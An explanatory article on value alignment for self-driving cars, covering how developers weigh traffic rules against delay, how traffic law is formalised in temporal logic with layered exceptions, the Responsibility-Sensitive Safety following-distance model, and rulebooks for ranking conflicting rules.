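# Value alignment for autonomous vehicles

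## What value alignment means for a self-driving vehicle

Value alignment for autonomous vehicles means making a driving system behave in line with the goals and values of the people it serves and affects. These people include passengers, nearby cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, and, less directly, the public whose legislature wrote the traffic code. They usually want the same things from a car, since all of them benefit when it brakes early and keeps its distance. When their wants conflict, a human driver decides on the spot, often without noticing, but the developers of an automated vehicle have to decide in advance for every car that runs the software. Their decisions make up the vehicle's target values, which are the particular goals, rules and priorities it should match.

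### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a person remains the driver, watching the road and staying ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving, including watching the road, and can bring the car to a safe stop without help, so the car can travel with nobody at the wheel.

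Tesla sells a Level 2 system under a name that suggests more automation. Its manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells owners "You are driving Model S at all times", and a cabin camera checks that they are paying attention. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a fleet of Level 4 robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service reached 14 cities in September 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California that month.

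The level of automation determines who can overrule the car. A Tesla driver who dislikes what the system is doing can override it by pressing the brake. A robotaxi passenger has much less say, and the developer's priorities stay in force until the next software update. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. The driver's window rolled down, and a company operator apologised through a speaker.

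A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed range, that developers designed it to handle. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) points out that the boundaries of such a domain are functional, not ethical or social. A domain might cover dry city streets below a certain speed without specifying whether a car on those streets should let someone merge. Rakow et al. (2025) propose a "value-aligned" operational design domain to fill that gap. They build it around value conflicts, situations in which a vehicle cannot satisfy all the goals that follow from its values.

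### From sensors to steering

Engineers build driving systems in two main ways. The older design is a chain of modules. A perception module uses sensor data to build a picture of the surrounding lanes, signals, vehicles and people. A prediction module estimates what those vehicles and people will do next. A planning module then chooses a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path and speed. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) puts the planner's horizon at about ten seconds. Within that horizon, the planner searches for the trajectory that does best on a set of criteria. Some criteria are hard limits, such as avoiding a collision, and others are things to minimize, such as jerky acceleration. The planner then converts the chosen trajectory into braking, steering and acceleration commands.

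An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The network takes in sensor input and produces a planned trajectory or control commands. Many real systems fall between the two designs, with learned parts inside a modular framework.

A self-driving vehicle has a policy, the mapping from what it perceives to what it does, whether its design is modular or end-to-end. In a modular car with a hand-written planner, an engineer can open the code and find the penalty for crossing a lane marking. An end-to-end network may treat lane markings just as consistently, but no single number in it represents that penalty, so the engineer has to watch how the network drives to learn how it treats them.

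### A van in the lane

A delivery van has stopped in a car's lane. A solid double yellow line separates the car from the oncoming lane, which is empty. The car can obey the marking and wait, holding up everyone behind it, or get the queue moving by crossing a line that drivers should not cross and using the oncoming lane to pass. The choice is unlikely to endanger anyone's life, but it involves law, safety, courtesy and time, and city drivers make it every day.

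Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a version of this case with algorithms that also run on test vehicles. Their controller looks for the steering that minimises a cost, a single number that grows as the driving gets worse:

$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

Here $e(i)$ is the gap between the car's predicted path and the desired path (the middle of its lane) at the $i$-th of $N$ moments ahead, and $\delta$ is the steering angle. The weights $C_1$ and $C_2$ set the balance between following the path and steering gently. If $C_2$ is high, the car drifts a little from its path to keep the steering gentle, and if it is low, the car follows the path closely but turns the wheel more sharply.

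On an empty road that formula is enough. Once an obstacle blocks the lane, the designer must also decide how to treat the lane line. Gerdes and Thornton first made it a hard constraint, a limit that no trajectory may cross. The car braked to a stop and stayed there, so the car and the obstacle together became a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. They then made the line a soft constraint, which allowed the car to cross it but added a penalty for doing so. The car now passed whenever passing had the lowest total penalty, while a separate hard constraint against collisions still prevented it from pulling into the path of an oncoming vehicle. Where the car cannot see far enough to rule out oncoming traffic, they would keep the penalty for crossing high and have the car use the shoulder, if that is safe.

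In an invented example, crossing the line carries a penalty of 60 points and each second of delay carries a penalty of 1. The car will cross if the expected wait is longer than a minute. If the penalty for delay is halved, the car will wait for up to two minutes. Physical measurements can't determine the right penalties, so whoever sets them is judging how much a traffic rule matters relative to other people's time.

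Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, once instructed its cars never to cross a double yellow line, but by 2015 they would edge over it to pass parked cars and slow mail trucks (Groden, 2015, *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you*). Even so, one rider told Bindley of sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, explained that the ban on crossing the line can conflict with the duty not to obstruct traffic. He said a person would go around a stopped delivery truck, and that Waymos now do too. The company had wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". The rider now takes them downtown without hesitation, but a pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo at a crosswalk began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front.

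Permission to cross a centre line also doesn't settle how long a vehicle may stay on the other side. In April 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco crossed a double yellow line to pass a group of cyclists and then drove at least a block on the wrong side of the road, according to The Washington Times (2024). Waymo said the car had begun a passing manoeuvre and stayed in the lane too long.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports how 18 experts on automated vehicles responded to a video of a case similar to that of the van. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines divide the road, and the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the lines,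 but they varied more in how they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other. These 18 specialists, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, do not represent cyclists or the public. Their responses nonetheless show that informed people can consider breaking a road rule the better choice even without an emergency.

Others reject this. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* argues that an automated vehicle should break a traffic law only when it must do so to avoid a collision, and that the habits of human drivers don't justify anything more. D'Amato and colleagues reach a similar position, partly on the grounds of democratic control. If automated vehicles follow the code strictly, lawmakers can change how they drive by changing the code, which they can't count on with human drivers. On this view, a developer who thinks a rule is pointless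 should raise it with the regulator. Gerdes is an author of both the 2016 chapter and the 2022 paper, which differ in emphasis. The chapter favoured treating traffic laws as costs to weigh, since people drive that way and may not accept cars that don't. The paper calls for obeying explicit rules and allows judgement only where the wording of the law does. That wording sometimes allows a car to pass the double-parked van. If a code bars crossing into the opposing lane "except when avoiding a hazard or obstruction", a developer may count the van as an obstruction. Where the code has no such exception, the two positions would have the car behave differently.

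### What a passenger means by "hurry"

The van example shows that driving involves choices of value, but it doesn't settle whose values should count or what should count as evidence of them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to build in. For the normative part, it lists six things that a system might align with. The differences among these six, which can sound like synonyms, become clear when a passenger gets into a car and says "hurry".

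The car could align with her instruction to hurry. Tesla's system has a setting called Hurry, one of five speed profiles that range from Sloth, which keeps the car under the speed limit, to Mad Max. Tesla defines Hurry as driving faster and changing lanes more often. This reading is narrow and fairly harmless, and it works because Tesla fixed the meaning beforehand. A system that took the word literally as its whole objective would minimise travel time without regard for amber lights or the passenger's motion sickness. Gabriel describes a similar problem with an artificial agent that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, without finishing the race.

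Perhaps the car should follow the passenger's intention. She probably means something like "get me to the airport before the gate closes, without scaring me or getting us stopped". To work that out from one word, a system needs to know a good deal about airports, passengers and police. Her intention can also be bad, since she may sincerely want the car to run red lights.

Instead of asking a driver what she wants, a car can learn from her revealed preferences, the ones her past behaviour shows. If she usually presses the accelerator when the car drives slowly, it can learn to drive faster. Gabriel's objections to this approach apply to driving with little change. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, since she may value her time or may just hate sitting behind trucks. Behaviour is also least informative about rare events such as emergencies, where mistakes matter most.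 And people do things that harm themselves and others, so the fact that she does something doesn't prove that a car ought to help her do it. Tesla's settings offer a small example of how easily evidence of preference can mislead. The profile a driver selects becomes the default for the next trip, so a faster profile chosen when she is late can remain in use when she is in no hurry.

The car could follow the passenger's informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she reasoned well and knew the facts. Many passengers would stop asking the car to weave through traffic if they knew that it would save only forty seconds, or that their flight was delayed. But a well-informed passenger may still prefer to save the forty seconds at a cyclist's expense. The car could instead serve her interests, meaning what is good for her, which surely includes arriving unhurt. However, something can be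 in her interest even if she has no right to it, such as cutting in at the head of a long queue.

The remaining target is values, meaning that the car does what it ought to do by the standards of an individual or a society. Gabriel prefers this target because it can include the others, leaving people free to direct the system within limits that protect everyone else. A car told to "hurry" might take the faster route and pull away briskly from lights while keeping its usual distance from cyclists. The reason for the hurry can matter too. D'Amato and colleagues quote a California appeal judge who wrote, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that no citizen should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

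Gabriel mostly considers cases with one person and one machine, where the first five targets are most plausible. They are much less plausible on a public road, because most of the people a car affects never gave it an instruction and have no trip history with it. His own answer is to align the machine with values, but he acknowledges that this leaves open who decides which values, and with what right. He thinks the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and that it would be a mistake to wait for the one true moral theory.

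### Three cars at a red light

Alignment overlaps with safety, legality and competence, and the four are easily confused. Safety concerns the risk of harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical car that rolls through stop signs whenever it finds the intersection clear, which improves overall safety by reducing rear-end collisions. People would probably still object to a machine that breaks the law by design. The paper also describes a hypothetical system that lowers total deaths but kills more emergency workers at roadside crash scenes. The lower total would not settle whether the system was acceptable, because it also matters who bears the risk. In a milder example, Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, but Bindley found San Franciscans still complaining about its cars' manners.

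Obeying rules does not guarantee alignment either. *HAVA* (2025) describes a driving policy trained in SUMO, a traffic simulator, under written safety rules alone. The policy was safe by those rules, but it drove so unlike people that the paper judges it unacceptable, because unwritten norms also shape human driving. Resemblance to human drivers is a debatable standard, since people do not always drive well, but the result shows that a set of rules can leave much of a vehicle's behavior unspecified. An act that looks illegal can also be the right one. D'Amato and colleagues mention case law that accepts running a red light to get an injured person to hospital.

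Competence is a system's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Suppose three cars run the same red light, and none is carrying an injured passenger who might justify it. Low sun blinded the first car's cameras, and its software continued as though the way were clear. The second car detected the light, but it had been trained by imitation learning, which teaches a policy to reproduce what human drivers did, and many drivers in its recordings went through just after the light turned red. The third car also detected the light, but went through because its developer had ranked speed above everything else.

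All three cars acted illegally and dangerously, but they need different repairs. Better cameras would have stopped the car with the sun in its lens, so its error is a competence failure. They would not have helped the other two, whose errors are value failures. The imitator learned what people do, when its makers presumably wanted it to learn what people ought to do. Gabriel argues more generally that a machine learning system cannot become ethical just by studying people's choices, because those choices are only facts about what people do, and people can be mistaken. The speed-first car followed its instructions exactly, so it is aligned with its developer's stated priorities but badly misaligned with nearly everyone on the road. More driving data would not help it as long as its developer ranks speed first.

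A bystander could not tell these cars apart, and investigators face the same difficulty with real ones. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Teslas that broke traffic laws with Full Self-Driving engaged, citing 58 incidents, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In a letter to the company that December, NHTSA (2025) said it would assess whether the system can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. The distinction between detecting and responding roughly matches the one between competence and values. According to InsideEVs, the regulator's 19 red-light cases include cars that failed to stay stopped, failed to stop fully, or failed to detect and display the signal's true state.

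The display offers some evidence of what went wrong. If the screen showed green while the light was red, perception failed. If it showed red and the car drove on, the fault may be in planning. But Tesla cautions that the display may not include everything the system takes into account, so a correct display does not prove that the part that chose the trajectory had the same information. Even if it did, an inappropriate response could come from a bad prediction or a software fault rather than a wrong priority.

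The distinction between a perception error and a value judgement also blurs in principle. Perception is never certain, so a designer has to decide how confident the software must be that a light is green before the car may proceed. A higher threshold makes the car stop unnecessarily more often and hold up traffic, but makes it less likely to run a red light. The car in the low sun may have had an ordinary camera and a threshold that someone set low to give a smoother ride, in which case its error was partly the result of a judgement about acceptable risk.

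### Written values and learned values

Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* says developers can put target values into a vehicle explicitly, in systems built on coded knowledge, or implicitly, through the learning of neural networks. In explicit alignment, developers write the values as rules, priorities or formulas that a person can read. The lane-line penalty in the van case is a simple example, and a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority, is a more elaborate one. In implicit alignment, a neural network learns values from data and stores them in its parameters, where nobody can read them directly.

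In the van example, if the cost of crossing the line is explicit, a regulator who thinks the car crosses too readily can ask for the number and dispute it. Gerdes and Thornton consider this a main advantage of their method, because programmers, regulators and other road users could discuss the priorities openly. But someone has to think of everything in advance, including how long the car should wait before passing and what it should do when the van's driver waves it past. A network trained on thousands of drivers passing vans may learn such details without anyone listing them, but it may also learn the impatience of drivers who passed on a blind bend.

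The two designs described earlier do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of alignment. A modular car can have a planner that learned its preferences from data. Engineers can also train an end-to-end network with an explicit reward function, a formula that scores its driving, although the network then learns only an approximation of the formula.

Developers whose vehicles learn from human driving still have to choose values, because they must decide whose driving to include and whose to leave out. Gabriel makes this argument about learning systems generally. He also doubts that engineers can perfect a method first and then load any values they like into it. Systems that maximise a score fit most easily with moral theories about maximising some good, and less easily with rights that no gain may override. Gerdes and Thornton met a practical form of this problem in their cost function. Weighting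 a collision with a pedestrian a million times more heavily than a jerk of the steering wheel can cause numerical problems and produce erratic, extreme commands. They preferred to remove collisions from the trade-off and make avoiding them a hard constraint.

Whichever method a developer picks, the values a vehicle has to match vary with its intended use and location, and with the local culture and law, according to Monash Lens. Tesla tells drivers in countries new to its system to be "extra attentive and overly cautious", because infrastructure, driving behaviour and traffic patterns differ between countries and the software has to adapt to them over time.

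## Writing traffic law as rules a machine can check

A developer who wants to write values into a car by hand can start with the traffic code, where a legislature has already put many of them into words. A judge can apply those words directly to a case, but software can apply them only after someone defines them in terms of things it can measure, such as positions, speeds and times. Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) gave a legal motive for doing this in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*. They argued that if a manufacturer can prove that its car always follows the traffic rules, nobody can hold the car responsible for a collision.

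Engineers can build the resulting formula into the planner, so the car rejects trajectories that break the rule. They can also run it as a monitor, a separate program that checks a planned or recorded trajectory and reports whether the rule holds at each moment. Monitors also work on recordings of human drivers, so researchers can test a formula on ordinary traffic. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a looser arrangement, in which the rules stay outside the driving software and serve only as advice to it. This suits a car whose software is proprietary or opaque.

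### A stop sign in temporal logic

Ordinary logic joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Temporal logic adds expressions for time. "Always p" means that p holds at every moment from now on, "eventually p" means that it holds at some later moment, and "p until q" means that p holds up to the moment when q becomes true. Metric temporal logic also attaches time limits, so a rule can require a car to do something within three seconds, or for three seconds. Some versions can also describe the past, using "once p" to mean that p held at an earlier moment.

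Most formalised traffic rules have the form "always, if the rule applies, then the car behaves in this way". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, reach that form in four steps:

1. Collect the rule from the statute, court decisions and lawyers' advice.
2. Restate it precisely in ordinary language, which lawyers can still check.
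3. Define the conditions it mentions in measurable terms.
4. Combine those conditions into a formula.

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which produced that work on motorways, later did the same for junctions. Its treatment of the German stop sign, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, is short enough to follow all the way through. The text for the sign reads, in translation, "A person operating a vehicle must stop and give way." Giving way has its own formula, which leaves the stopping. Restated precisely, the car must stand still in front of the stop line for at least a set time before it enters the junction. The software then needs a test for each condition:

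| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The line is in front | A stop line for the car's lane lies ahead, less than 1 m away |
| The car is standing still | Its speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero, to allow for measurement error |
| The car is passing the line | The line is in front at one time step and not at the next |
| The sign applies | The map shows a stop sign for the lane, and no working traffic light controls the junction |

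With $G$ for "always", $O$ for "once" and a required halt of three seconds, the rule becomes:

$$G\big((\text{passing line} \wedge \text{stop sign} \wedge \neg\,\text{traffic light}) \Rightarrow O\,(G_{[0,3]}(\text{line in front} \wedge \text{standing still}))\big)$$

The formula requires that before the car crosses the line at a stop sign with no working light, it has stood still for three seconds with a stop line just ahead. The "once" operator has no time limit, so a proper stop at the previous junction would also satisfy the formula. This is harmless if the monitor checks one junction at a time, as the researchers assume.

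The researchers added the three seconds and the one metre, since the text for the sign contains neither. Most people would say that a driver who halts for two seconds, or a metre and a half short of the line, has stopped, but that driver violates the formula.

When Maierhofer and colleagues tested the stop-sign rule on traffic recorded at two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied. Most of the rest rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it. The 90% figure overstates compliance, because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign, so compliance among those that did must have been lower. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, address this problem by also measuring violations only over the time when a rule applies. On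 that measure, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind, while the violation rate over the whole recording was close to zero.

Recorded traffic also helps find mistakes in the formulas. Esterle and colleagues note that if nearly every driver breaks a rule, the formalisation is probably wrong. This check works for gross errors, but it can't show whether "stop" should mean a halt of two seconds or three.

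### Words without numbers

"Stop" is nearly measurable already, but many other terms in traffic law are not. German law lets a driver overtake only at a "substantially higher speed" than the other vehicle. A court has interpreted this as 10 km/h faster for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars because they found no other. The same code lets drivers leave the right-hand lane if "traffic density justifies" it, but gives no figure for density. Esterle and colleagues' monitor treats traffic as dense when a vehicle has at least eight others within 20 metres.

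The number chosen for a threshold can change a rule a good deal. German law forbids drivers from impeding traffic by driving too slowly without good reason. In the Munich group's motorway rules, a car with a clear lane ahead breaks this rule once it is 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, below the speed it could drive. A car could therefore drive at 80 km/h where 130 is allowed and still comply, though the drivers behind it might think it was impeding traffic.

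Legislators had reasons for leaving exact numbers out of traffic law. Courts have to decide cases on poor evidence, as Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues point out, so a rule that depended on exact distances would often have been useless. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) adds that traffic rules are based on what people can judge reliably, so they use the relative positions of vehicles and avoid accurate comparisons of speed. An automated car records the surrounding traffic precisely, which removes much of the evidence problem. But a vague term also lets a court take account of circumstances such as fog or a frightened horse, which a fixed threshold doesn't allow unless the rule provides for them.

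Vague terms in a traffic rule can be defined separately from the rule's structure. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, first write the rule with a term such as "safe distance" left undefined. They then define each term in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generate the monitor's code from the result. A regulator who disagrees about the distance can change that definition without rewriting the rule. Another option is signal temporal logic, which gives a number for how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule, or how badly it breaks it. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider this useful for terms like "sufficient distance", though someone still has to choose the threshold between satisfying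 the rule and breaking it.

The UK Highway Code has a further complication, because most of it is advice. Rules with "MUST" in capitals rest on statutes, and breaking one is an offence. Most of the others describe what a good driver does, in phrases such as "should" and "take extra care". *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) formalised part of the section on junctions (rules 170 to 183) in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into the logic programming language Prolog. This lets lawyers read the same text that the car uses.

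Because the encoded rules are readable, their gaps are easy to spot. Rule 171 tells drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". An example in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) encodes the requirement to stop but not the requirement to wait for a safe gap, which is the harder part. Rule 170 tells drivers to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The encoded version omits the condition that the driver is turning, so a car going straight on would have to give way to a pedestrian waiting at any arm of the junction.

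Some rules assume a human driver. In law, negligence means carelessness or inattention, which Sartor and colleagues describe as states that only a human mind can have. It is unclear what inattention would mean for a car whose cameras are always on. Sartor and colleagues propose judging the car's performance instead, by whether it drives at least as safely as a careful person would in the same conditions. Testers can apply this standard once they have defined how a careful person drives.

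Other rules assume that the driver can understand people. The Munich junction formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' hand signals, so a car could satisfy every formula and still drive past an officer signalling it to stop.

### Exceptions in layers

German drivers must overtake on the left, but they may pass on the right in dense traffic, in most built-up areas, from an acceleration lane, and where lanes diverge from the main carriageway. Esterle and colleagues handle this by adding the negation of each exception to the rule's "if" part, so that a car must not pass on the right if traffic is not dense, the car is not in an acceleration lane, and so on. This works when the exceptions are known and each one simply switches the rule off.

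Sometimes the law's list of exceptions is incomplete. Where a lane ends, German law requires drivers in the continuing lane to let merging cars in alternately (the zip rule). It also gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, without making the zip rule an exception. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes finding such conflicts by modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks, and running the automata side by side. Resolving a conflict requires ranking the rules by priority.

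An exception can also replace one duty with another. A car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, start with the basic rule that if the car is at a junction and the light is red, it must be stopped with the line in front of it. They then add a layer:

$$G\big((\text{at junction} \wedge \text{red}) \Rightarrow (\text{line in front} \wedge \text{stopped}) \vee (\text{ambulance behind} \wedge \text{crosses line})\big)$$

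The new rule contains the original unchanged, and an engineer can add more exceptions in the same way. Retraining a neural network to handle each one would take much longer. But the "or" ($\vee$) only permits the car to cross. A car that stays put and blocks the ambulance behind it still satisfies the first half of the conclusion, and therefore the whole formula. Manas and Paschke count staying put as a violation, so their formula is weaker than the rule they intended.

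SLEEC rules, which were developed outside driving, close that gap. Townsend and colleagues introduced them in 2022 to cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for autonomous systems. Lawyers, philosophers and people who know the setting start from broad principles and a list of what the machine can do. They draft a rule, look for conflicts and refine it until none remain. In the standard example, a nursing home robot opens the curtains when a resident asks. If the resident is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why, unless the resident is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

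Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this pattern into logic. They observe that "unless" by itself settles less than it seems to. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open what happens if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. The words "in which case" supply the missing half:

$$\varphi \text{ unless } \psi \text{ in which case } \chi \;=\; (\neg\psi \Rightarrow \varphi) \wedge (\psi \Rightarrow \chi)$$

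The red-light rule could be written in layers: stop at the line, but if an ambulance with its siren on is behind, cross the line to let it through, unless someone is on the crosswalk. A car that blocks the ambulance when the crosswalk is clear would then break the rule. But each layer adds something for the car to detect, and "highly distressed" is no easier to measure than "with caution".

Sartor and Wyner acknowledge that no list of exceptions is ever complete. Their stop-sign rule applies only if "there is an exception for the vehicle" is false. Emergency vehicles always have an exception, while an ordinary car can claim one on the spot by supplying a justification, such as taking a patient to hospital. Afterwards a "validator", which plays the part of a police officer or judge, decides whether the violation deserves a penalty. The system is a proof of concept, and the published rule accepts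 any justification, which leaves the validator with the hard question of which reasons are good enough. In the simulation, a car in a hurry is more likely to speed or to skip a stop when it sees nobody it might hit.

Language models offer another way to avoid writing down every exception in advance. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that finds the law relevant to a scene, such as a school bus with flashing lights, and uses a language model to generate advice for the planner on what that law requires.

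Checking the rules also takes time. Manas and Paschke tested two exceptions, the ambulance and a pedestrian crossing against a green light. They had to edit the scenarios by hand because recorded traffic contains hardly any such cases. Each rule took about 2.7 seconds to evaluate, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 35 metres in that time. They therefore suggest running the check only when something like an ambulance appears. In June 2026, *Explainable Compliance in AD*, a talk at the Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, still described continuous checking of traffic law inside the vehicle as an emerging concept. No one has formalised a whole traffic code for this purpose. Researchers usually start with a subset, such as motorway rules.

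### Duty of care as a distance

Beyond its specific rules, the law expects drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others. This duty of care, which comes from tort law, is very vague. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, tried to express it mathematically. They called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

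Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision and that it leaves room for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not aim for absolute safety, because a car surrounded by others cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and the only sure way to avoid being surrounded is to stay off the road. RSS formalises five common-sense rules: drivers should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on right of way, should take care where the view is limited, and should avoid any crash they can without causing another.

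The first of these becomes a minimum following distance. A rear car at speed $v_r$ follows a front car at speed $v_f$, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, at a rate $b_f$. It stops within:

$$\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it brakes. In the worst case it is accelerating throughout that time, at a rate $a$, so it covers $v_r\rho + a\rho^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate $b_r$ or harder until it stops. The gap at the start has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

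$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

The "max" means that a negative result counts as zero. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The cars are therefore closest either at the start or at the end.

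If the gap falls below this minimum, the rear car must brake at $b_r$ or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the gap was safe just before, the calculation guarantees that the rear car stops in time. Once stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. A car that follows the rule will never run into the one in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed.

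Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. It then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and another 55.1 m while braking from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore about 40 m, or two seconds of driving. If the rear car can reliably brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the minimum gap to 22 m.

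The mathematics doesn't determine whether 40 m or 22 m is the better gap. The shorter gap fits more cars on the road and leaves less room for others to cut in. But it requires the car to brake at 6 m/s² whenever the gap becomes unsafe, which is harder on the passengers and on anyone following closely. It is also too short if the road is too slippery for the car to brake that hard. The assumption about the front car involves a similar choice. Allowing for the front car stopping instantly would require a gap of 65 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that extreme because traffic could not flow normally. They conclude that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

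The Munich group's motorway rules contain a similar formula, based on the German requirement to keep enough distance to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. They assume a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. At 20 m/s these values give a gap of about 7 m, while the earlier interpretations of leaving room to stop gave 22 and 40 m. The rules also allow the car three seconds to restore its distance after someone cuts in. Even by this lenient standard, only 63% of more than 2,500 recorded vehicles always kept a safe distance.

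Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any national traffic law. Its inventors at Mobileye can answer that the duty of care is itself law and that they set out to match how people interpret it, but no court has to accept their interpretation. Esterle and colleagues note that RSS checks a car against only one other vehicle at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed it that way. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest, which takes little computation. This also keeps the demands consistent, because a car never has to speed up for a tailgater while braking for the car ahead.

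*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS depends on a line between assertive driving, which it permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids, and that each society draws this line for itself. The paper also objects that the original rules are not written in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences rigorously, and it restates them in a logic of obligation and permission. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to prove that the rules for following another car prevent collisions and that the model is optimal along the direction of travel. The proof holds for any braking values, so it can't show which values are reasonable.

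The engineering association IEEE addressed that problem in IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. It lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should take into account, including how hard a vehicle ahead might brake, but does not set values for them.

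## Ranking the rules when they conflict

A monitor can detect that a trajectory breaks a rule, but sometimes every trajectory open to the car breaks one. A car behind a stopped van, for example, must either cross the line or block the road. To choose, its planner needs a measure of how bad each violation would be and a way to determine which rule matters more. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to specify both, called a rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed it for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

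### How badly a trajectory breaks a rule

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that assigns a number to an outcome, where an outcome is everything the car and the road users around it did. Zero means the car complied fully, and a higher number means a worse violation. Engineers can derive the function from a temporal-logic formula, write it by hand or fit it to data.

A yes/no rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h scores 0 if the car stays below the limit throughout and 1 if it doesn't. Once the car has exceeded the limit for a good reason, such as getting out of an ambulance's way, this rule gives it no reason to slow down again, because two seconds at 50 km/h score the same as ten minutes at 90. Censi and colleagues prefer to measure the time the car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as it can. They also offer a version that multiplies this time by the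 largest excess. The two measures can rank the same violations differently. If only time counts, four seconds above the limit with a peak of 55 km/h is worse than two seconds with a peak of 75. If the excess counts too, the shorter violation is worse, at 60 points against 40.

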